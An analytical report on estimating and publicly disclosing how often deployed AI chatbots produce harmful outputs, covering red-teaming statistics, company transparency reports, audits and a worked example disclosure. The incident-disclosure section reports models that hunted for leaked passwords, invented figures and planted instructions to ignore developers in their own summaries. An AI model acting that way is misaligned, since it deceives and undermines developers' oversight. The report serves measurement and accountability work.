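With the mix above, 1,000 real attacks would include 900 clumsy ones, which produce 9 harmful outputs, and 100 skilled ones, which produce 40. If the monitoring system detects 90% of the clumsy attacks and 10% of the skilled ones, it finds 820 attacks, or 82% of the total. But those 820 attacks produce only about 12 of the 49 harmful outputs. A developer could therefore detect most attacks and still miss most of the harm they cause.

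The developer can partly correct for this by having its red team attack the real product without warning the monitoring team. The share of these attacks that the monitoring system flags estimates its recall for skilled attackers, as long as real attackers behave like the red team.

### When testers find nothing

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to elicit a harmful output and all of them fail. If a program drew the attempts at random from a fixed collection of attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate for that collection. If experts instead chose each attempt after seeing how the last one went, the bound doesn't apply to any defined population. The result then shows only that those experts didn't succeed with the time and tools they had.

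*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or miss some of what a model can do. A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the testers had advantages that real attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. This assumes nobody steals the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safety training too.

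Red-teaming can also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. For the two that held, the test gives only a lower limit on the cost for the methods that FAR.AI tried. Using any of these costs to estimate how often harmful outputs occur in deployment would require knowing how many people are willing to pay that much.

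### Estimating failures nobody has found

If testers keep finding the same failures, few may be left, whereas if nearly every find is new, many probably remain. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. The simplest version, capture-recapture, needs two teams that test the same model separately:

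estimated total = (failures team A found × failures team B found) / failures both found.

Suppose team A finds 40 failures and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If team B's 30 failures are also 30% of all failures, the total is 100. Together the teams have found 58 different failures, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that the model stays the same, that the teams don't influence each other, and that they agree on which failures count as the same. It also assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, which is very unlikely in red-teaming. Suppose both teams are sure to find 20 easy failures, and each has a 1% chance of finding any one of 1,000 hard ones. Each team would find about 30, with about 20 in common, so the estimated total would be about 45, while the true total is 1,020. Having found about 40 different failures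 between them, the teams would believe that about five remained when there were about 980.

The statistician I. J. Good published a related method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next break will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of breaks. If testers achieve 200 breaks and ten kinds appear only once, the chance is about 5%. This holds only if the testers keep searching in the same way. In a contest, people who copy one another's attacks add repeats and make the search look more complete than it is, while prizes for new attacks discourage repeats and make it look less complete. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the missing kinds are or how often ordinary users would encounter them.

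### When one success is too many

For some failures, the rate matters less than whether they can happen at all. A Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis argues that expected loss, the probability of an event times its consequences, is not enough for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. A single reply containing a working design for a biological weapon could do enormous damage, because the recipient could copy it and pass it on. A developer that learns of a reproducible way to get such a reply should block it without first estimating how many users would try.

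The Center for Countering Digital Hate applies the same standard to children. "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once," it said in the release that Newsroom America summarised. The argument is strong for replies that give a child instructions for suicide, but weaker for some others the center counted, such as those that make drug use seem normal.

Testing can't prove that a failure will never happen, so even under this standard a developer has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 capable people a year try to get a weapon design, and the developer wants to keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 1%. Each person's chance of success must then be below about one in 100,000. To show this by direct testing, the developer would need about 300,000 independent failed attempts, each as skilled and persistent as a real attacker's whole campaign.

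## What do company transparency reports leave out?

Outside testers can't see real traffic, so the public depends on what AI companies choose or have to publish. Most of their regular publications are counts of enforcement actions, case studies of misuse, scores on hard test sets, or disclosures of incidents. All four are useful, but none measures how often a model produces harmful outputs.

### Counts of enforcement

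OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police and other authorities between July and September 2026. It didn't give a figure for an earlier quarter, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or the number of users or conversations (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also didn't publish the number of accounts it had banned, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

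If a billion people used ChatGPT that quarter, OpenAI referred about one in 5 million of them to the police. The rate could be this low because very few users threaten anyone, or because OpenAI's systems miss most of those who do. It also depends on OpenAI's threshold for referral. Its policy is to notify the police when trained staff review an automated flag and find an imminent and credible risk to others. A looser reading of "credible" would produce more referrals from the same conversations.

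A referral also concerns what the user wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. One of the cases OpenAI cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his son. Rijo reports that he denies guilt and that his lawyer complains OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's answers. The case would count as one referral whether those answers were exemplary or terrible.

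Ban counts have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in early 2025. The number then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and to 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
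|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans is the number of accounts, times the share that break the rules, times the share of those that the company catches. An eightfold rise could come from any of these. Suppose a company starts with 100 million accounts, of which 0.5% break the rules, and it catches 10% of the offenders:

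| What changes | Accounts banned | Share of all accounts that break the rules and aren't caught |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 0.45% |
| Detection improves from 10% to 80% | 400,000 | 0.1% |
| Accounts grow from 100 million to 800 million | 400,000 | 0.45% |
| Offenders rise from 0.5% to 4% of accounts | 400,000 | 3.6% |

The last three rows have the same ban count, although uncaught abuse is 36 times as common in the last row as in the second.

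Anthropic's total also combines bans for different offences, with no breakdown by reason. In early 2025, Anthropic described bans for breaches of its Usage Policy, which covers misuse. Its later reports also mention its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, so the 11.4 million may include accounts banned only for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One spammer can also open thousands of accounts, so the total can exceed the number of people banned.

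The share of ban appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in early 2026, which suggests that a higher proportion of the new bans were mistakes, though Anthropic could also have become more lenient on appeal. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and people who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals isn't the false positive rate for all bans.

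### Child-safety reports

AI companies also publish how many reports of child sexual abuse material they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

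Reports rose 79-fold in the first of those years, but the number of pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over a similar period, so reports per user rose about 20-fold and pieces of content per user about sixfold. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in the article attributed the increase to investment in reviewing capacity, more products that accept images, and growth in users. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

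The counts also cover more than what the model produced. OpenAI reports uploads and requests, so a report can concern an image that a user already had or a request that ChatGPT refused. OpenAI may also send several reports about one user or image, and it includes follow-up reports in the total.

Anthropic now gives more detail. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. These reports contain no information about Claude's replies. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for detecting new material, and 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming. These categories total 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. For the previous half-year, Anthropic gave a count of "pieces of content" (5,005) instead of reports, so readers can't calculate the growth between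 the two periods.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Briefly notes that Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not what share involves AI. NCMEC's reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", but Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies use it to mean different things. Amazon alone filed hundreds of thousands of reports with an AI component in the first half of 2025. In its 2025 data, NCMEC counted more than 133,000 reports that mentioned generative AI but didn't include enough information to determine how anyone had used it.

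### Case studies of misuse

Case studies describe how particular people abused a model and how the company responded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators began with AI-written social media posts and found a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

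Unlike a ban count, a case report shows what the abuse looked like and how much it achieved. It can also help other companies recognise the same group. But investigators choose which leads to follow, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. If it published two reports on Russian influence campaigns one year and four the next, the increase could be due to more campaigns or more investigators. OpenAI can also describe only the campaigns it caught, and the most skilful operators are the least likely to be caught.

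A case study is also weak evidence of the model's failure rate. Many of the individual requests in an influence campaign, such as one for a short post about a think tank, would look harmless on their own. An evaluator who judged each reply separately might find no rule violations in the whole campaign, so such cases are closer to harmful use than to harmful outputs.

### Scores on hard test sets

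When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card with safety scores. The main one is called not_unsafe, and it is the share of test replies in which a language-model judge finds nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. A score of 0.8 means that the judge found forbidden content in 20% of the replies. These are some scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model:

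| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Non-violent crime, with a jailbreak | 0.926 | 0.957 |

The first four tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates are, in OpenAI's words, "not representative of average production traffic". The last two rows show how much the choice of prompts matters. The October version failed 20% of the time on requests for help with a crime, but only 4.3% of the time on the test that added jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks are meant to make a model more likely to comply. The jailbreak test probably started from easier requests, or used known jailbreaks that the model had already learned to resist.

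We can't convert these scores into real rates by dividing by a fixed number. In the earlier example of sexual content, GPT-5.1's failure rate on the hard prompts was about 125 times its rate in real traffic, but GPT-5.2's was 44 times. Dividing GPT-5.2's test score by 125 would have predicted about 31 harmful replies per 100,000, but the real figure was 88.7.

The scores are better suited to comparing two models on the same prompts, provided the test is large enough. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts in each category. If each had 1,000, chance could easily explain the drop in the extremism score from 0.933 to 0.925, but not the rise in the mental health score. Comparisons across several years are harder because the new tests may change, according to OpenAI. If it replaced prompts that its models now handle well with harder ones, a model's score would fall even if the model stayed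 the same.

### Incident disclosures

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents of model misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026, in addition to the break-in at Hugging Face. One model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email addresses, and invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Another, an unreleased model in the Astra family, wrote instructions to ignore its developers' messages into summaries that it would later read. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

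These accounts show that the behaviour can happen, and often how. To estimate a rate, we would also need to know how many summaries the model wrote. Twenty-seven cases would be a serious and common fault in 10,000 summaries but a very rare one in a billion. The count of "incidents" is also inconsistent, because one disclosure can cover a single session or dozens.

The number of published incidents is a minimum, because an incident must be noticed, flagged, and approved before it is published. Suppose a company's monitoring notices 20% of incidents, employees flag half of those for disclosure, and reviewers publish half of those flagged. Ten published incidents would then mean about 200 real ones. If better monitoring noticed 40%, the company would publish 20 for the same 200 incidents, and its safety record would look twice as bad.

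OpenAI's new disclosure process makes some of these filters visible. Any employee can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leadership if overruled. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company discloses cases voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

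The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI disclosed it, so a chart by publication date would misleadingly show a sudden rise in misbehaviour in September 2026. Several incidents happened during training, so they don't belong in a rate for deployed products. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would also reward secrecy, because a company that published nothing would have a count of zero.

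### Calls for recurring figures

When OpenAI released estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, Steven Adler, who once led product safety there, welcomed them but objected that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*). In a New York Times essay in October 2025, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler called for companies to publish figures on mental health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter. He noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish recurring data on other harms.

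A single snapshot can't show whether fewer users are in distress than before. Reporting on a fixed schedule would allow that comparison. It would also stop companies from choosing when to publish, a problem that better measurement can't solve. In a blog post quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler argued that companies tend to share information that makes them look in control. If a company publishes only after good quarters, the series can be misleading even when every figure is accurate.

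Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, three former US consumer-protection officials writing for Georgetown Law (2025), also objected that OpenAI had chosen its own categories without explaining why it left out others, such as substance abuse, and hadn't described its method in detail. They want consistent criteria, measurements over time and real-time safety data. Real-time data would be of little use for the rarest failures, because daily samples would contain too few cases to distinguish a real change from chance.

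### The report OpenAI has promised

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will discuss violence prevention and "other community safety issues", explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to them, and describe new safeguards and policy changes. It will also include anonymised examples and "relevant data".

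OpenAI hasn't said which data it will publish. It hasn't committed to reporting the number of referrals by country, the number of banned accounts, or the error rate of the system that predicts whether a user is under 18. It also hasn't promised the recurring mental health figures that Adler asked for, although the report's subject is broad enough to include them. A regular schedule is still an improvement, because readers will see which figures disappear from one edition to the next.

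The first two editions of OpenAI's report may be hard to compare. In the same post, OpenAI announced several safeguards, including one that lets ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that these safeguards would start rolling out within weeks. The first edition will therefore cover at most about two months of automatically ended chats, and the second up to six. If OpenAI reports only totals, the number of ended chats could triple with no change in what users write.

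### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on content moderation. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the standard template, which covers government orders, user complaints, appeals and the use of automated tools, broken down by category, country and month. Legislators wrote these duties for services that carry other people's content, so they fit a chatbot's own replies poorly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that only some parts of its Claude.ai service fall under the law and that the template doesn't always suit the service.

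According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the account behind it counts as two. It also classifies warnings to users as "suspension", so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people who lost access.

The DSA does require an error rate for the automated tools that moderate content. In its report for 2024, under the heading "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", OpenAI stated that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it gave no error rate. The score could have risen from 0.5 to 0.71 or from 0.6 to 0.85, and readers could not work out from either pair of scores how many harmless items the tool removes. Even an error rate for the tool would not measure how often ChatGPT produces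 something harmful.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI will face stricter duties from January 2027. It will have to assess systemic risks, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The duties cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is unclear how far they extend to ordinary chat. If they do cover chat, researchers could request the data needed to estimate the rate of harmful outputs, but the designation doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish that rate.

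Laws on advanced AI models focus on severe risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Its voluntary code of practice adds a written safety framework and a report on each model for the regulator. California's frontier-model law, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, has similar aims and also requires developers to report incidents. As enacted, none of these laws requires a company to publish how often its deployed models produce harmful outputs.

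### Reasons for withholding rates

A company can publish a rate for a large population without identifying anyone, though privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations themselves. Anthropic's researchers produced their rate without reading individual chats. In very small groups, one case might be recognisable, such as a rare crisis in a small country, but a company can merge these groups before publishing. Privacy makes the rate harder to check than to publish, because an auditor has to read at least some of the conversations behind it.

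A company might also worry that publishing its rates would help attackers. A detailed table might show, for example, that requests for weapons advice succeed 20 times as often in one language as in others, and attackers would then know where to start. An overall rate, such as one harmful reply in 100,000, gives them no method, so the company could publish that immediately and the breakdown after fixing the weakness. Gray Swan already publishes how often attacks succeed against named models while keeping the attacks private.

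A better objection to publishing a rate is that the measurement is unstable. Changes in the judge, the users or the product can move a small rate, and a journalist may report this as a change in safety. But Meta and YouTube have published prevalence for years despite similar problems. When Facebook couldn't measure terrorist content precisely, it published an upper bound. An AI company could do the same, and could run each new judge on an old sample to see how much the new judge alone changes the rate.

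All three arguments are weakened by OpenAI's deployment simulation study, which includes the rates at which a judge flagged real ChatGPT replies in 20 categories, including hate and help with violent crime. The company could publish those rates regularly.

Legal exposure is probably a company's strongest reason not to publish a rate. A published rate is a written admission that the company knew its product sometimes failed, and multiplying it by billions of messages gives an alarming total. The Pulitzer Center reports that seven families sued OpenAI a month after it released its mental health estimates, though the timing doesn't show that the estimates prompted the lawsuits. Withholding a rate offers limited protection, since courts can order a company to hand over internal measurements, and that possibility may discourage companies from measuring at all. The first company to publish takes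 a risk that its competitors avoid, which is an argument for requiring the same figures from every company.

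## What would a defensible public number contain?

A law that required every AI company to publish a rate of harmful outputs would also have to specify what information the company must publish with it. On its own, a figure like "0.004% of replies" could leave out the riskiest users, depend on a judge that misses most violations, or come from a sample with only two harmful replies.

The idea of publishing such a figure predates most of the methods for measuring it. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calling on AI companies to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect it, and report how often it occurred. They pointed out that this requires only a small sample of conversations. The sample can be a small share of traffic, but for rare outputs it must still contain millions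 of replies.

### A worked statement

A company might publish the following about an invented chatbot called ExampleChat:

> From January to March 2027, we estimate that 3.9 of every 100,000 ExampleChat replies broke version 4 of our safety rules (95% interval 3.0 to 5.1), or about 390,000 replies. We drew 2 million replies at random from 10 billion, which is 80% of the product's traffic. We have no estimate for the other 20%, which came from temporary chats, business accounts and users who don't share their data with us. Our automated judge flagged 2,062 replies. Two reviewers read each one separately, and a specialist checked every reply that either of them called harmful. They confirmed that 62 were harmful, or 3.1 per 100,000 (2.4 to 4.0), and these came from 60 users. The judge wrongly flags about 0.1% of harmless replies. It caught 80 of 100 harmful replies that we had found in other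 ways, so we divided 3.1 by 0.8 to get 3.9. We also checked 100,000 random unflagged replies and found none harmful. Of the 62 harmful replies, 51 were minor, 11 were serious and none were grave. The rate of grave replies is below 0.19 per 100,000 (95% upper bound), so there could have been up to 19,000. Risky requests made up 0.2% of prompts, and 1.5% of the replies to them were harmful. With last quarter's mix of prompts, the overall rate would have been 2.4 per 100,000, compared with 3.0 last quarter. We updated the judge on 1 January and ran the new version on last quarter's sample, which changed that quarter's rate from 2.9 to 3.0.

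Readers can use the version number to identify which rules the company applied, and the tiers separate the 11 serious violations from the 51 minor ones. The company would also have to publish the rules, with examples of borderline cases. Without a careful check against the rules, permitted outputs can be counted as violations. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

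The statement gives the share of traffic outside the sampling frame because no interval accounts for that traffic. It also gives the number of users, which shows that the 62 cases don't come from one or two people.

Human review removes most of the judge's false alarms, but reviewers make mistakes. About 2,000 of the flagged replies were harmless. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of them, that would add 20 false cases, almost a third of the published count. This is why a specialist checks every apparent violation.

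### How uncertain recall widens the interval

With 62 harmful replies, sampling error alone is about 12.7% of the rate (1/√62). If we knew that the judge caught exactly 80% of harmful replies, we could divide the rate and both ends of its interval by 0.8. But the company estimated this share, the judge's recall, from 100 known cases, so it has a relative error of 5%. The combined error is √(12.7² + 5²), or about 13.6%.

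| Evidence about recall | Estimated rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is exactly 80% | 3.9 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| Judge caught 80 of 100 known cases | 3.9 | 3.0 to 5.1 |
| Judge caught 16 of 20 known cases | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.4 |
| No known cases; 100,000 random unflagged replies, none harmful | 3.1 or more | 2.4 to about 7 |

The second and third rows rely on the known cases resembling the harmful replies in ordinary traffic. Those cases may differ, because a company finds them through complaints, red-teaming and earlier samples, which catch the most obvious violations most easily. If the judge's real recall were 50%, the rate would be 6.2 per 100,000, outside the published interval.

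The last row avoids this assumption but is much less precise. At 80% recall, the judge would miss only about 16 harmful replies among the 2 million, so a random check of 100,000 would find fewer than one of them on average. The company should publish both results, because the first gives a usable estimate and the second bounds how wrong that estimate could be.

### Comparing one quarter with the next

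In the example, the overall rate rose from 3.0 to 3.9 per 100,000, while the rate on a fixed mix of prompts fell from 3.0 to 2.4. The share of risky prompts had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. At the old share, risky prompts would contribute 0.1% × 1.5%, or 1.5 harmful replies per 100,000, and ordinary prompts about 0.9. This suggests that the model improved while its users sent a larger share of risky prompts.

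However, neither change is statistically clear. Last quarter's rate came from 48 confirmed harmful replies and this quarter's from 62, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the company would need about 9 million replies each quarter. It could compare the models with fewer replies by giving both the same risky prompts, because these would produce many more harmful replies per prompt.

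### How close do existing figures come?

Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4 rates that meet much of this specification. They give the unit (one reply), the product, the dates (12 to 26 March 2026), the sample size, the excluded traffic and a short description of each category. They also list corrections to their earlier figures. Readers can calculate rough intervals. If the rate of 15.9 per 100,000 for help with violent wrongdoing comes from all of the roughly 700,000 conversations, it represents about 111 flagged replies, with an interval of about 13 to 19 per 100,000.

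The estimate lacks the judge's recall and false positive rate, severity tiers, and the share of ChatGPT traffic that the sample covers. Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated the judges for its system cards, but they don't give the error rates. The interval of 13 to 19 therefore describes how often the judge flags replies, and the rate of harmful replies could lie well outside it.

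Pinterest has nearly the opposite gap. It doesn't make the prevalence public, but Dobi and colleagues describe how it validates its judge, when it corrects for errors and how it investigates sudden rises. After an alert, the system labels the same items again, and experts review the violations that most influence the estimate before Pinterest accepts the rise as real.

### When the sample contains no harmful outputs

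A company that finds nothing should publish an upper bound, not zero. By the rule of three, the bound for grave replies in the example is 3 / 2 million, or 0.15 per 100,000. Dividing by the judge's recall of 80% raises it to 0.19. This assumes the judge's recall is as high for grave violations as for others, which the company should test separately.

Publishing the bound also gives companies a reason to check more replies. A company that checked 10,000 replies and one that checked 2 million could both truthfully announce "no grave violations" if they found none, but their upper bounds, assuming perfect recall, would be 30 and 0.15 per 100,000. A company can also pool its samples if the rules and the product stay roughly the same. Finding no grave violations in four quarterly samples of 2 million replies each would lower ExampleChat's bound to about 0.05 per 100,000.

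Williams and colleagues handle zeros differently. They add half a case to the count and one reply to the sample, so no cases in 200,000 replies becomes 0.25 per 100,000. This avoids dividing by zero when comparing forecasts, but a reader could mistake the result for a measured rate. The 95% upper bound for the same sample is 1.5 per 100,000, six times as high.

For severe failures, even a good bound on their rate may be too loose to reassure people. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than deployment simulation for severe risks that rarely occur. A company should therefore publish its red-teaming results alongside the bound, without combining the two into one number.

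### When the rate comes from a model

Importance sampling and extrapolation can produce estimates far below any rate that a sample can confirm. Suppose ExampleChat's owner extrapolates a rate of one in 50 million for grave harms. The owner should label this a modelled estimate, list the assumptions, and report how much the estimate changes under reasonable alternative assumptions. If a slightly curved line fits the data as well as a straight one and gives one in 2 million, readers need both figures.

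The company should also test the method on a rate it can count. In the example, serious replies occurred about 0.7 times per 100,000, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2. The company could use the same method to estimate that rate without using the count. An estimate of 0.6 would be encouraging, while 0.05 would be a good reason to reject the method. Passing this test would still leave a large gap, because the claimed rate of grave replies is about 350 times lower than the rate of serious ones.

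### Four ways to check the figure

Publishing a forecast before release and scoring it afterwards makes it harder for a company to choose favourable categories or tests once it knows the results. Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, so outsiders can compare the original plan with the final paper. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, also calls for evaluators to register their plans and justify departures from them. The weakness is that the company uses its own judge to measure both the forecast and the outcome.

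Outsiders can do the second check themselves by replaying public conversations through the model. Forecasts from WildChat were typically within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so this check could expose a published rate that is wildly wrong, but a company that reported a third of its true rate would probably pass.

An auditor with access to the logs can check much more by drawing a new sample, having independent experts label it, and comparing the number of replies in the sampling frame with the company's computing records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of access, including to system logs and the tools companies use to monitor their models. They also want auditors to choose their own metrics. An auditor who only rechecks the company's sample can confirm the arithmetic but won't notice if the company left out a risky product.

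Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out significant deception. For now, the accuracy of even an audited rate would depend partly on the company's honesty.

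The audit would also need to state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A rate would lapse, for example, after the release of a new model or a major change to the judge.

A shared definition is the only one of the four that allows comparisons between companies. When Sheahan and Carroll compared models from four developers, they used a judge model to classify outputs as misaligned, without a written rule, because developers disagree about what models may produce. This treated every developer alike, but it made the definition depend on one model. A better shared definition would start with a few outputs that every developer forbids, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, and use the same examples, unit and human-labeled test set for every developer.

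If a company could publish only two of these checks, the best choice would be an audit, which helps establish whether the figure is true, and a shared definition, which helps establish whether it measures the same thing as a competitor's.

### Who is proposing standards?

Most recent proposals concern how outsiders should test models, not how companies should measure real traffic. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent evaluators, wrote a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, states that AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce generally gives developers at most 60 days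 before it publishes a security flaw in a public system.

Governments are working on common methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a broad standard for testing AI but doesn't expect its draft to prescribe particular methods. A company could probably follow such a standard and still choose its own sampling frame and judge.

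Developers support outside testing, but with more conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, endorses third-party assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the exact system they tested, the tools it could use and the checks they made on the results. Disclosing the same details would improve a prevalence report, but the list doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing one.

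Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, and disclose them to approved government bodies. Including both results would improve the ExampleChat statement. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful replies and users receive 3.9 per 100,000, the model is producing 39 per 100,000. Anyone who got around the filter would receive harmful replies at the higher rate.

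Some regulators can already demand figures. Australia's online safety regulator can require AI services to report once or at regular intervals and can seek penalties if they don't, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. In the US, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for a state legislative commission, recommends a law requiring chatbot companies to provide evidence for independent oversight.

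The EU's Digital Services Act may offer the most direct access. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already studying whether Google's AI Overviews take traffic from news sites, using the law's provision for approved researchers. Researchers could make a similar request about ChatGPT's search function once the law's stricter duties apply to it, at the end of November 2026 according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these duties (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*), so researchers can't yet use the same route to compare it with rival chatbots.

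### Can a company game the definition?

If ExampleChat's owner removed minor violations from its rules, its published rate would fall from 3.9 to 0.7 per 100,000 with no change in the replies. Readers could detect this from the log of changes and the severity tiers. But if the rules were too narrow from the start, only a definition that the company doesn't control could correct the problem.

A company can also game the judge without changing the rules. Suppose it trains the model to avoid replies that the judge flags, and this cuts the harmful replies that the judge catches from 62 to 31 but leaves the 16 or so that it misses. If the company still assumes 80% recall, it will report 1.9 per 100,000, when the true rate is about 2.3. The rate has fallen, but by less than the company reports, and the error grows if the company repeats the process. To prevent this, the company has to measure recall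 again with new human labels each time and keep those labels out of training.

### Would rankings reward companies with low-risk users?

They would if they used only the overall rate. Compare ExampleChat with CodeHelper, an invented assistant for programmers:

| | ExampleChat | CodeHelper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are risky | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Harmful replies to risky prompts | 1.5% | 3% |
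| Harmful replies per 100,000 ordinary prompts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Rate per 100,000 on ExampleChat's mix | 3.9 | 6.9 |

CodeHelper has the lower overall rate but fails twice as often on risky prompts. The companion figures show this, so the design mostly answers the objection. But the two companies may classify different prompts as risky, and programmers' risky requests may be easier or harder to refuse than other users'. A sample of 2 million CodeHelper replies would also include only about 400 risky prompts, too few to estimate the failure rate on them precisely. A fair ranking would need both companies to run a shared set of risky prompts as well.

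### Does a small percentage reassure people falsely?

OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI was trying to emphasise how small the share was, and converted the company's figures to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week.

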